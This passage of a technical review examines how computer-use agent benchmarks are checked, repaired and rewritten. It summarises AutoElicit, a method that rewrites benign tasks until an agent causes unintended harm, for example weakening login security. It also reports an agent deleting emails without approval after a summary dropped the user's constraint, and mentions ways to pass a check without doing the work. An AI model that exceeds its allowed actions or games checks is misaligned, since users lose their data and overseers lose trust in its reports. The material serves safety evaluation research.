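ServiceNow took the opposite approach to Xue and colleagues by removing language-model judges from WebArena and requiring structured answers, which a program converts to a standard form before comparing them. For example, "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. This allows some variation without a model judge, but someone has to anticipate which variations are harmless.

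When only the check changes, developers can regrade old attempts if they saved enough information, then report how much of a score change came from the new check. ServiceNow's software regrades attempts using the agent's answer and a record of its network traffic. If the instruction changes, developers have to run the agent again, because it might have acted differently under the new wording.

### What reviewers miss when they inspect only failures

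In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (October 2026), Gan, He and colleagues reviewed GPT-5.5's failures on 165 tasks selected from WebArena. They changed a failure to a success only when the evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements. They tested four versions of the agent, all with a form of structured memory, and gave two of them a guide to the steps that similar tasks require.

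| Version of the agent | Successes under the original check | Successes after review |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, up to 15 steps | 49 | 58 |
| Memory and guide, up to 15 steps | 49 | 61 |
| Memory, up to 25 steps | 43 | 57 |
| Memory and guide, up to 25 steps | 51 | 63 |

The review raised scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points and changed how the versions compared. Under the original check, the agent without a guide appeared to complete six fewer tasks when it was allowed ten more steps. After the review, the difference was one task. A developer who relied on the original scores might have wrongly concluded that longer attempts were harmful.

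The reviewers looked only at failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores. If the original check had also passed some bad attempts, as OSWorld's spreadsheet check can, those would still count as successes. Dong and colleagues point out the same limitation in their own audit. The corrected scores therefore count more of the good attempts as successes, but they may be too high.

Repairs based on reports from agent developers may have a similar bias. A developer has good reason to report an unfair failure but much less reason to report an undeserved pass. Repeated repairs can therefore make a test more lenient, even if every report is justified.

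For OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab looked for both kinds of error before release. Several strong agents attempted each task, and annotators used the attempts to revise unclear instructions and checks. They also searched for ways to earn credit without doing the work. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the check covers only the stops, an agent could pass with a driving route. It is better to make changes before release because there are no published scores to compare with yet. These agents may still gain a small advantage, since the annotators have seen how they solve the tasks and can make sure the checks accept their solutions.

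### Rewriting a task until an agent does harm

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents *AutoElicit*, a system that rewrites tasks for a different purpose. The system revises the instructions of harmless OSWorld tasks until a computer-use agent does something unsafe that the user didn't intend. Nobody attacks the agent or hides malicious text in its files. In one case, an agent that was supposed to set up a single restricted account weakened the login security of the whole machine.

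The researchers count a harmful result only if the agent worked towards it, usually because it misunderstood what the user wanted. They don't count slips, such as clicking Delete instead of Save. When an agent writes out its reasoning, they use it to tell the two apart, although the written reasoning may not fully reflect how the model reached its decision.

They started with 66 ordinary tasks. For each one, a language model used the initial state to propose plausible harms and draft small changes to the instruction that could make them more likely. Other models scored the drafts. This left 361 seeds, each with a possible harm and a first revised instruction.

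Two nested loops then refine each seed. In the outer loop, the agent attempts the task, one language model summarises the attempt, and another judges whether the agent did any harm. If it did not, a model uses this feedback to revise the instruction. In the inner loop, a panel of models checks each revision before the agent receives it. The instruction must sound like something a real user might write, have a safe interpretation, and not ask for the harm. If a revision fails, the model must correct it before the agent tries again. The process stops once the agent does harm under an acceptable instruction, or after ten rounds.

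When GPT-5 wrote the revisions, the system found unsafe behaviour by Claude 4.5 Haiku for 72.5% of 109 seeds from operating-system tasks and 60.8% of 194 seeds from tasks that use several applications. Operator's rates were higher, at 81.6% and 67.8%. The automatic judge rated the harm by Claude 4.5 Haiku as high or critical for about one seed in ten.

The inner check is needed because the loop could otherwise produce instructions that ask for something harmful. When the researchers removed it, the quality of the instructions fell substantially, as expected. The share of seeds that led to harm also fell, possibly because agents are more cautious when a request sounds suspicious.

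### Why these rates are not frequencies

The 72.5% rate is the share of seeds on which Haiku behaved unsafely at least once in up to ten attempts. It isn't the share of attempts that were unsafe, even on these unusual tasks. The chance of at least one harmful attempt grows with the number of tries, as it does for a judge's false passes. If an agent has a 10% chance of doing harm in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of doing harm at least once in ten. This is only a rough guide to AutoElicit, where the chance can change with every revision.

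Repeated tries also make it harder to tell whether refinement works. Jones and colleagues report that 68.8% to 86.2% of the successful cases needed at least one revision after the seed. But each revision also gives the agent another chance to cause harm. If an unchanged instruction had a 10% chance of causing harm on each try, about 85% of the successes within ten tries would still come after the first. To measure the effect of refinement, the researchers would need to run each seed ten times without changing it.

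The researchers ran the original tasks five times each with Haiku and Operator. For each agent's main results, they kept only the tasks that led to no harm in these runs. This makes it less likely that the harm comes from the original task, but five runs are too few to show that a task is safe.

| True chance of harm in one run | Chance of no harm in five runs | Chance of harm at least once in ten runs |
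|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 18% |
| 10% | 59% | 65% |
| 20% | 33% | 89% |
| 45% | 5% | more than 99% |

A task on which the agent does harm 45% of the time would pass the five-run test once in 20 tries. Most tasks with a 10% rate would pass.

The published counts suggest that the original tasks were much safer than this on average. Haiku caused no harm in any of its five runs on 58 of the 66 tasks. If every task carried the same risk, the chance of harm would be about 2.5% per run, and ten runs would produce harm on about 23% of the tasks. The revised instructions led to harm for a much larger share of seeds, so repetition alone can't explain the result. The new wording does seem to make unsafe behaviour more likely, though it's unclear how much the later revisions add to the first.

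Some of the reported harm also comes from errors by the automatic judge. The loop stops at the first attempt the judge labels harmful, so a false alarm has up to ten chances to end the search. The researchers took the 30 seeds in each group that had produced the most severe harm with Haiku and tried them with Claude 4.5 Opus. In the operating-system group, with GPT-5 writing the revisions, the judge flagged harm for 28 seeds (93.3%), but people confirmed it for only 17 (56.7%). The gap was smaller for tasks with several applications, where the judge's rate was 90.0% and the confirmed rate was 80.0%.

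People confirmed 79.5% of a larger set of automatically detected cases. Applying that share to Haiku's 72.5% would reduce it to about 58%. This correction is rough because the researchers chose many of the checked cases for their severity, but the unverified rates are probably too high.

### Trying the revised tasks on other agents

It is fairer to test the finished instructions on agents that had no part in producing them. Jones and colleagues took 117 instructions that people had confirmed to cause harm with Haiku or Opus and ran each one three times on seven other set-ups. Between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions led to harm at least once, depending on the agent. The dangerous behaviour therefore also occurs in agents that the loop did not use to find it.

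These figures still count an instruction if the agent did harm in any of three attempts. An agent that did harm at least once on 35.0% of the instructions could have an average rate per attempt between about 13%, if every instruction were equally risky, and 35%, if the same instructions caused harm every time. For a figure of 53.8%, the range is about 23% to 54%. The average rate per attempt would be more informative, reported together with the same agent's rate on the original instructions.

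EvoCUA-32B had the lowest rate and OpenCUA-72B the highest, and both are open models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in between, at 41.0%. The instructions came from searches against two other Claude models, so these rates shouldn't be read as a safety ranking. Searching against EvoCUA might have found different weaknesses and produced a different order. An agent can also appear safe because it gets stuck before it could do harm.

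Comparing the rates from the original searches would be worse. Opus's rates, 85.0% and 86.7%, were higher than Haiku's, but this doesn't show that the more capable model is less safe, because the researchers didn't restrict Opus's seeds to tasks with no harm in the baseline runs, and they used only 60 seeds per group.

To estimate how often an agent does harm in ordinary use, one would also need to know how often people write requests like these:

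rate in use = sum over all requests of P(request) × P(harm given that request)

AutoElicit searches for requests on which the agent is likely to do harm, and it provides almost no information about how common such requests are. Suppose one request in 10,000 resembles the ones it found, and the agent does harm on 20% of them. That is one harmful attempt per 50,000 requests. This rate may still be unacceptable for an agent with millions of users, and developers can use the discovered cases to fix the agent. But they would need a sample of real requests to find out whether the rate is one in 50,000 or one in 500.

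### Tests made of tasks an agent has failed

Choosing tasks by their earlier results can distort a score even if nobody rewrites them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested whether language-model agents can learn from failure alone in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (October 2026). They ran each model three times on every candidate task and kept only the tasks it failed every time. The agent then worked through these tasks, writing notes or changing its own tools and procedures after each failure. The tasks included household chores in a simulated world, online shopping and web navigation.

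If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, the task has a 34% chance (0.7³) of passing a filter that keeps only tasks the model failed three times in a row. The model would still complete 30% of such tasks on the next try without having learned anything. If the success rates of the candidate tasks were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the model would complete about 20% of the selected tasks on its next attempt, and a developer who assumed a starting score of zero would mistake this for progress.

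Zhao and colleagues had agents retry each failed task after updating their notes or tools, and the agents completed some of them. They would probably have completed some of these on a second try without the updates. The evidence from new tasks is more reliable, because the researchers compared agents with and without the stored experience on the same tasks. Most agents improved little with it, and some got worse. In four of five set-ups, agents with stored experience did no better than those without it, even when the researchers kept only experience that people had verified as correct. Learning from successful attempts helped considerably more.

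The selection also makes models difficult to compare. Each model had its own set of failed tasks, so a stronger model faced a harder set. If a strong and a weak model both recover 20% of their failures, they haven't done equally well.

Selecting tasks that agents failed also selects broken tasks. *WebChoreArena* (2025), another web benchmark, reviewed 229 WebArena tasks that three different agents had all failed, and found errors in the task or its check in about 134 (58.5%). Those faulty tasks were about a fifth of the 684 it started with. A "hard" benchmark made from the 229 failures without review would have had mostly faulty tasks. Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by using verified versions of their benchmarks, including WebArena-Verified. ServiceNow also audited its tasks before offering a hard subset.

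### What to publish with a score

Anyone reporting a score should state which version of the tasks and checks produced it, because different versions can share a benchmark's name. XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified as an update in the same place as the original, and Epoch AI notes that people often still call it OSWorld. The hard subset of WebArena-Verified had 137 tasks in the paper but has 258 in a later release. ServiceNow's result files identify the version with a revision number for each task, the software version, and checksums, which are short codes that change whenever the tasks or the grading code change.

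Researchers should also say which tasks they left out and why. *Web$hell* (2026) reports a score on 789 of the 812 WebArena-Verified tasks and explains that the other 23 needed a copy of Wikipedia that its developers couldn't download. A reader can then calculate that the missing tasks could change the score by less than three points. *OSWorld* has 369 tasks, but many evaluations exclude eight that require Google Drive, which can change the score by about two points.

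If people have corrected the results by hand, a report should give the original and corrected scores side by side, as Gan and colleagues recommend. It should also say whether the reviewers checked successes as well as failures. If an agent's own developers repaired the tasks, they should publish the changes so that others can test their own agents on the same tasks.

Researchers who build a test by repeated rewriting should name the agent whose attempts guided the rewriting and report the number of rounds, the number of attempts in each round, the rule for stopping, and the number of starting tasks they discarded. Once the wording is final, they should run the tasks again on that agent and on agents not used in the rewriting, and publish both the average result per attempt and the share of tasks with at least one hit. Without the new runs, a reader can't tell how much of the result comes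 from the task and how much from stopping at a lucky attempt.

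## How can repeated rewriting lose the original intent, and what prevents it?

A rewritten task can be feasible, suitably difficult and easy to check, but still prepare an agent for something nobody wants. Whether it has lost the original intent depends on whether that intent means the purpose of the parent task, the purpose of whoever wrote the seed task at the start of the chain, or what the agent's future users will want from it.

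No human writes ACuRL's seed tasks, and ACuRL deliberately abandons the purpose of a mastered parent task by requiring that new tasks not resemble it. The loop can still serve future users if the new tasks are like the ones they would ask for. Drift, by contrast, is unintended. For example, a developer who wanted an agent for teachers would have a drift problem if, after several rounds, most tasks involved adding connectors between shapes.

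A repaired test should still be the same task. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) sets four conditions for this in written problems. The rewrite must keep the facts, keep the goal and every constraint, accept the same answers in the same format, and give away no part of the solution. Making a task harder or easier breaks these conditions by design, so the writer has to decide which constraints to keep. In *EvoMCP* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which deals with agents that call software functions, the task generator specifies both the behaviour to introduce and the requirements to retain.

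### How a chain goes wrong

The invented chains of rewrites below start from requests that a teacher might make while planning the school trip described earlier. Each rewrite looks reasonable compared with the version before it.

| Cause | Seed task | After one rewrite | After two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped constraint | Make a PDF of the presentation for parents without the staff telephone numbers, and leave the original unchanged. | Make a PDF of the presentation without slide 6. | Delete slide 6 and export the presentation as a PDF. |
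| Too much simplification | Find the cheapest coach for 20 pupils on 12 June. | Find a coach for 20 pupils on 12 June. | Open a coach company's website. |
| Preference for what a judge can check | Make the cost table easier for parents to read. | Make the top row of the cost table stand out. | Put the top row of the cost table in bold. |
| Preference for what is easy to imagine | Put the pupils into four groups, keeping brothers and sisters together. | Sort the pupils by group. | Sort the pupils by surname. |
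| Inherited error | Add the total cost to the table on slide 3. | Add a "Total" row with the value £479. | Write "£23.95 per pupil" on slide 1. |

In the PDF chain, the teacher ends up without the staff numbers that were in the original file. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call instructions such as "leave the original unchanged" side constraints in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Removing one leaves the main goal intact but changes which actions are acceptable. The researchers studied the summaries that language models write when a conversation becomes too long to keep in full. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the side constraints the researchers had inserted.

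They also asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before the conversation was condensed into a summary, and deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the constraint. Most of these conversations were about 100,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), and summaries of shorter conversations kept constraints much more often. A generator that rewrites a two-sentence task should lose far less than 83% of the constraints, but it could easily lose the same kind of constraint.

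Simplifying a task is useful when an agent can't do all of it. Finding any coach is good practice for finding the cheapest one, but only if the agent later has to compare prices. Otherwise, part of the original goal is lost. SynthAgent had a similar problem when it changed a task about vitamin supplements to one about "Health & Household" products.

A judge can easily verify that a table's top row is bold, but bolding it may not make the table easier to read. ACuRL's ban on open-ended wording favours such easily checked tasks from the first round, which creates a gap between the tasks and real requests. That gap need not grow with each rewrite if the rule stays the same, but it would grow if the pipeline also kept discarding the tasks its judge was least certain about.

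In the cost chain, the generator misread the £95 for lunch as £59. The final task no longer mentions the table, so a reviewer who sees only that task can't find the mistake. An agent that works out the correct £25.75 per pupil would fail the task. This is a risk whenever accepted tasks become seeds for later rounds, as in EvoMCP, although its checks should catch some errors first.

Small losses can add up quickly. As an illustration, suppose a task has five constraints and each has a 95% chance of surviving any one rewrite, independently of the others. The chance that all five survive n rewrites is

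0.95^(5n)

If each of a task's five constraints independently has a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite, the chance that all five survive is 77% after one rewrite, 46% after three and 8% after ten. The 95% is an assumption, not a measured rate. The calculation counts a task as a failure even if it keeps four of its five constraints. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) uses the same standard for revised text, which succeeds only if every constraint holds in the same draft.

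### What happens to text that models rewrite many times

Researchers have tested this kind of accumulation with versions of the telephone game, in which a message changes as players pass it on. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times. In one original news story, a lorry driver was fined because a load of slabs fell on a passing car. In the version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined. After 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation.

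The models lost facts faster when translating through Thai than through French, and faster still in longer chains. With four intermediate languages and two models, only about 5% of the facts matched the original after ten rounds. The models also lost facts when they simply rephrased text in English over 100 rounds. They had only seven to nine billion parameters, so current models should do better.

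Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked at where the texts end up. They started with 20 texts written by people and ran chains of 50 steps with six models, five times for each combination. In some chains the model had to rephrase the text, in others to take inspiration from it, and in others to continue it. The researchers measured four properties of the text, including its length and difficulty, and fitted a line for each:

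final value = I + s × initial value

If s is 1 and I is 0, the text keeps its original value. If s is close to 0, the starting text hardly matters, and every chain ends near the same value. When s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the text's value towards I / (1 − s). The pull towards that value was weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing.

This suggests that a generator given a loose instruction to invent something new will return to the kinds of task it produces most often. ACuRL's prompt gives GPT-5 a lot of freedom to invent tasks, but each task has to fit a real document, which should keep some variety in the pool. Nobody seems to have measured s for computer-use tasks.

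The usual remedies work better for some kinds of change than for others. Mohamed and colleagues found that a model preserved more facts when given stricter prompts or a lower temperature, which makes its word choice less random. With almost no randomness, their model lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stabilised. But *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that repeated paraphrasing made medical texts sound increasingly certain, and that removing the randomness increased this distortion by 9% to 20%. In a task, the same tendency might turn "put the table on one page if it fits" into "put the table on one page".

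It is also hard to predict the result of a long chain of rewrites from the first one or two. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounts file by category and merging it again. After two edits, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same on preserving the documents, at 91.5% and 91.1%. After 20, they scored 48.3% and 64.1%. Even the three best models, the leading ones in early 2026, lost about a quarter of the content on average.

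For those three, the damage was less than a constant rate of loss would produce. GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3% over the first pair of edits. If it had lost the same share in every pair, 56% would have remained after ten pairs, but 71.5% did. The 46% in the illustration could be too pessimistic for the same reason.

### Pressure to improve

In most telephone games, the model is asked to preserve the text, but a task generator has to change it. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) reports an experiment closer to making a task harder. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints. In one condition, the model wrote a single proposal. In another, the user asked over six turns for changes such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component."

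Human raters, who didn't know the model or the condition, found a violated constraint in 7.7% of the single proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure. Adherence fell much less when the user just said "Continue" for six turns. When asked after the fifth turn, the models could still restate the brief with about 97% accuracy, but they often then wrote a proposal that didn't follow it.

A generator can have the seed's constraints in its prompt and still write a task that breaks them. How often this happens depends heavily on which model generates the task and which model judges it. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of proposals that failed to respect every constraint under pressure ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Claude Opus rated most of the failures it found as stretching a constraint rather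 than clearly breaking it.

Kruthof found that adherence stopped declining after the second turn, although the proposals kept getting more complicated. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small model exceeded a word limit on the second and third rewrites of a passage, then complied again after a reminder. Kruthof's reminders after the second and fourth turns helped some models but not others.

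Unlike all these chains, a computer-use pipeline lets the generator look at the software again before each rewrite, so it can check that slide 6 exists and that lunch costs £95. This should prevent many factual errors from accumulating, but it doesn't protect requirements that the screen doesn't show, such as that parents shouldn't have the staff's telephone numbers.

### When a model writes its own curriculum

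In R-Zero, a training loop for mathematics, tasks also depend on the results of earlier rounds. It uses two copies of a language model, a questioner and a solver. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The questioner earns the most reward when half of the answers match the most common one. The solver then trains on questions where 30% to 80% of its answers match the most common one.

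In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds with a four-billion-parameter model. Its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2% to 49.1% in the third round, then fell to about 34.6% by the tenth. To find out why, they had GPT-5.6-Sol assess 200 questions from each of the first five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Of the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter, only 27.6% were valid.

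The filter made the problem worse. A question with a missing condition can produce several different answers, and so can a question of suitable difficulty. Based on these shares, an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass the filter as a valid one.

To test whether invalid questions harm training, the researchers trained the same model on two versions of a 1,273-question set. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one version and repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol in the other. The model scored 46.5% after training on the version with invalid questions and 49.9% after training on the repaired version.

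Variety declined too. Three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero penalises repetition by comparing wording, so the questioner could repeat the same calculation in new words. The penalty treated the most common type as 22 separate groups.

*R-Diverse* (2026), which tries to prevent this repetition, includes some questions from R-Zero as examples of increasing difficulty. One asks for the smallest number n for which n² has exactly twice as many divisors as n. No such number exists, because a square has an odd number of divisors and twice a whole number is even. The question for the next round asks for the smallest perfect cube whose digits multiply to a perfect square, and the answer is 1. Someone checking only for more complicated wording would have thought the questions were improving.

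Later methods have avoided the collapse, at least for a while. R-Diverse raised its model's average mathematics score in each of five rounds, taking it from 49.2% to 56.5%. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) starts each round's questioner from the latest solver, so that earlier questioners' tendencies don't carry over.

Li and colleagues first train the solver to recognise invalid questions, and keep 10% of that training data in later rounds so that it doesn't lose the skill. A frozen copy of the original model also compares each new question with eight others from the same batch. If it finds one of the same type, the questioner earns no reward. A question has about a 43% chance of passing when 10% of the batch shares its type, and a 6% chance when 30% does. After ten rounds, their model was 5.8 points above its starting score, while R-Zero's was 11.6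 points below.

Labels that a model produces for its own training don't always get worse. In *J-Zero* (2026), the model generates pairs of answers and predicts which is better. For one kind of pair, an independent evaluator agreed with the prediction more than 60% of the time in every round. For another kind, the prediction was that splitting a question into parts gives a better answer. The evaluator agreed only 21.1% of the time at first, but more than half the time after the first three rounds, when the model could solve the parts reliably.

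ACuRL is probably less likely to collapse than R-Zero was. R-Zero rewards its questioner when the answering model is uncertain, so the questioner can learn to write confusing questions. ACuRL doesn't train GPT-5, which writes its tasks, and its judge looks at the screen instead of taking a vote among the agent's answers. But ACuRL's three rounds are too few to rule out a later decline, since R-Zero was also still improving in its third round.

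The problem with the filter does apply here. An agent might respond to OSWorld's ambiguous text-box instruction one way on some attempts and the other way on the rest. If the judge accepted only one reading, the task would have a medium success rate, and a pipeline that selects tasks for their learning signal would keep it. Suppose 6% of generated tasks are ambiguous, and 90% of those have mixed outcomes, compared with 45% of the clear ones. Keeping only tasks with mixed outcomes would raise the ambiguous share from 6% to about 11%.

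### How to measure drift

A developer can list the seed task's constraints before the first rewrite and count how many survive. At each rewrite, the generator labels each constraint "keep", "change" or "drop", and a reviewer compares the new task with the list. A missing constraint counts as drift if it was labeled "keep" and as deliberate replacement if it was labeled "drop". A model can help with the comparison, but people should check some of its work. In Kruthof's study, people marked 61 of 486 constraints as stretched or violated, while the model judge marked only 26.

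Another method is to show people a seed and one of its descendants without saying which came first or how many rewrites separate them. They could then judge whether an agent that had learned one task would be useful to someone who wanted the other. This would detect the loss of a purpose that nobody had written down as a constraint. Some of the pairs should be unrelated, to show how often people see a connection that isn't there.

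If rewritten tasks are meant to reflect what future users want, they should be compared with real requests. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected such requests through a website where people set up a computer, write a task, watch two anonymous agents attempt it, and choose the better one. The researchers removed duplicates, irrelevant requests and weak agents, leaving 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents. Some requests were ambiguous or open-ended, and ACuRL's prompt forbids such tasks.

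The agents ranked differently on this collection than on OSWorld. When the researchers divided 1,000 of the collection's tasks into those that resembled OSWorld and those that didn't, the ranking also differed between the two groups. An agent can therefore do well on one kind of task without being equally good at what people ask for.

These requests only approximate ordinary use, because 821 of the 1,058 people were paid participants, and someone inventing a task for a test may not ask for what they need at work. Still, a developer could mix these requests with generated tasks and see how easily reviewers tell them apart. If this became easier with each round, the generated tasks would be moving away from the requests, while no change between rounds would suggest a constant gap, as one would expect from a fixed rule about wording.

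Scores on held-out tasks written by people are the most common evidence. Xue and colleagues report them for ACuRL, along with a human audit of whether the tasks were valid, but not how close the tasks stayed to their parent tasks or to real requests. Trace2World also includes results on another team's benchmark and on real phones. Gao and colleagues report gains of 10 to 17 points on three benchmarks, but they used attempts at those benchmarks to decide what to train next, so the results aren't fully held out.

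ACuRL's detailed scores show that results from a few tests are weak evidence of drift. When Xue and colleagues trained UI-TARS on Impress, its average score in the other five programs rose from 17.1% to 23.0% after two rounds, then fell to 20.6% after the third. Almost all of the fall came from a drop of fewer than two passed tests in the email program.

Held-out scores can also miss drift entirely if the benchmark, like the generated tasks, contains only precise requests.

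### What the safeguards cost

No experiment compares these safeguards for computer-use agents, so the table is based partly on the related evidence above and partly on how each safeguard works.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting from the seed | Losses that build up over several rewrites | Difficulty is harder to raise gradually | A constraint lost in a single rewrite |
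| Editing only on evidence | Unnecessary changes | A reliable way to detect problems | A feasible task that nobody wants |
| A fixed model of the software | Invented features and behaviour | Building it, and rebuilding it after updates | The purpose of the task |
| Revising the check with the task | An instruction and check that disagree | A new check to write and test each time | An instruction and check that share an error |
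| Human seeds in the mix | Loss of skills and kinds of request that later tasks leave out | People's time, and fewer places for new tasks | Needs that the seeds don't cover |
| Human audits | Problems that automatic checks miss | People's time in every round | Rare problems, if the sample is small |

**Rewriting from the seed** takes little extra work and limits how much the losses accumulate. In the earlier illustration, every version would be one rewrite away from the seed, so all five constraints would survive 77% of the time, even in the tenth round. The generator can still use the latest feedback to set the new version's difficulty. But the versions will tend to stay close to the seed, which doesn't suit a loop like ACuRL that is meant to cover more of the program over time.

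A developer who prefers to build on the latest version can store the constraints separately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did this for conversations, using a second model to extract the constraints and add them to the summary unchanged. Retention rose from 17% to over 90%. But an agent can still violate a stored constraint. In their inbox experiment, repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. The pipeline should therefore check the finished task against the list, preferably with a different model from the one that wrote it.

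**Editing only when evidence calls for it** leaves fewer chances to lose part of the original intent. SynthAgent changed its tasks about twice per attempt, compared with 8.6 times for Explorer. With the same assumed loss rate, all five constraints would survive 60% of the time after two changes and 11% after 8.6. The comparison is a little unfair to Explorer because its first tasks are vague and have few constraints to lose. Evidence that an agent has stalled can be misleading, as in the earlier case of a filter hidden behind a button.

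A fixed model of the software, like Trace2World's frozen descriptions of apps, preserves facts about what the program can do. Checking tasks against it would rule out one that relies on a missing feature, but not one that deletes the teacher's only copy of slide 6. The model also becomes outdated. Xue and colleagues found that changes such as a new software version or a different screen resolution reduced agents' scores by as much as 51%, so a developer can't ignore them just to keep the description stable.

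When a rewrite changes the required result, the check has to change too. EvoMCP keeps the old check if the success criteria stay the same. Otherwise, it revises the check and tests it on examples that should pass and examples that should fail. This catches a mismatch such as an instruction that asks for slide 5 and a check that looks at slide 4. It doesn't catch the £23.95 error if the instruction and the check both use that figure. To catch that, someone has to compare the new task with the original document or the seed.

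Human seeds give the agent regular practice at things that people have asked for. The evidence for mixing them with rewritten tasks comes mainly from relabelling, where robots did best when they kept training on their original goals as well. The seeds need replacing periodically, because an agent can overfit to a fixed set, as ACuRL's apparently did. They also need to come from users, because seeds that annotators wrote to be easy to check would preserve the annotators' habits and might not help with what users want.

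**Human audits** are the only safeguard here that can catch almost any of these problems, but they need larger samples than developers tend to use. ACuRL's audit covered only eight tasks for each program in each round. If 5% of the tasks for one program in one round had a particular fault, a sample of eight would include a faulty task only 34% of the time. A sample of 48 would include one 91% of the time. Auditors also need to see the seed or the parent. Without it, they would probably approve "Delete slide 6 and export the presentation as a PDF", because it is clear and feasible.

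For most pipelines, the best first steps are probably to store a list of the task's constraints and to compare a small sample of seed tasks with the tasks rewritten from them. Both take much less work than building a model of the software, and they address the task's purpose, which screenshots can't show.

### When departure is useful

Protecting the original intent too strictly limits what an agent can learn. Trace2World's agent learned more from newly composed tasks than from its seed tasks, and no small group of people can anticipate everything that users will ask. A generator that never went beyond its seed tasks would pass every test of constraint retention but still produce an agent with a narrow range of skills.

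The seed can also be wrong. If the teacher asks for a £515 total and the coach price then changes, a good rewrite should update the total. If the original wording is ambiguous, the rewriter has to choose one meaning, and some people would have used the same words to mean something else.

An easier task can leave out a constraint as long as a later task restores it. SENTINEL does this when it makes a simplified task harder again. For example, an agent can first practise exporting a PDF without having to leave out telephone numbers. But if no later task requires it to leave something out or keep the original file, it may never learn to do so, even though every task it practised was valid.
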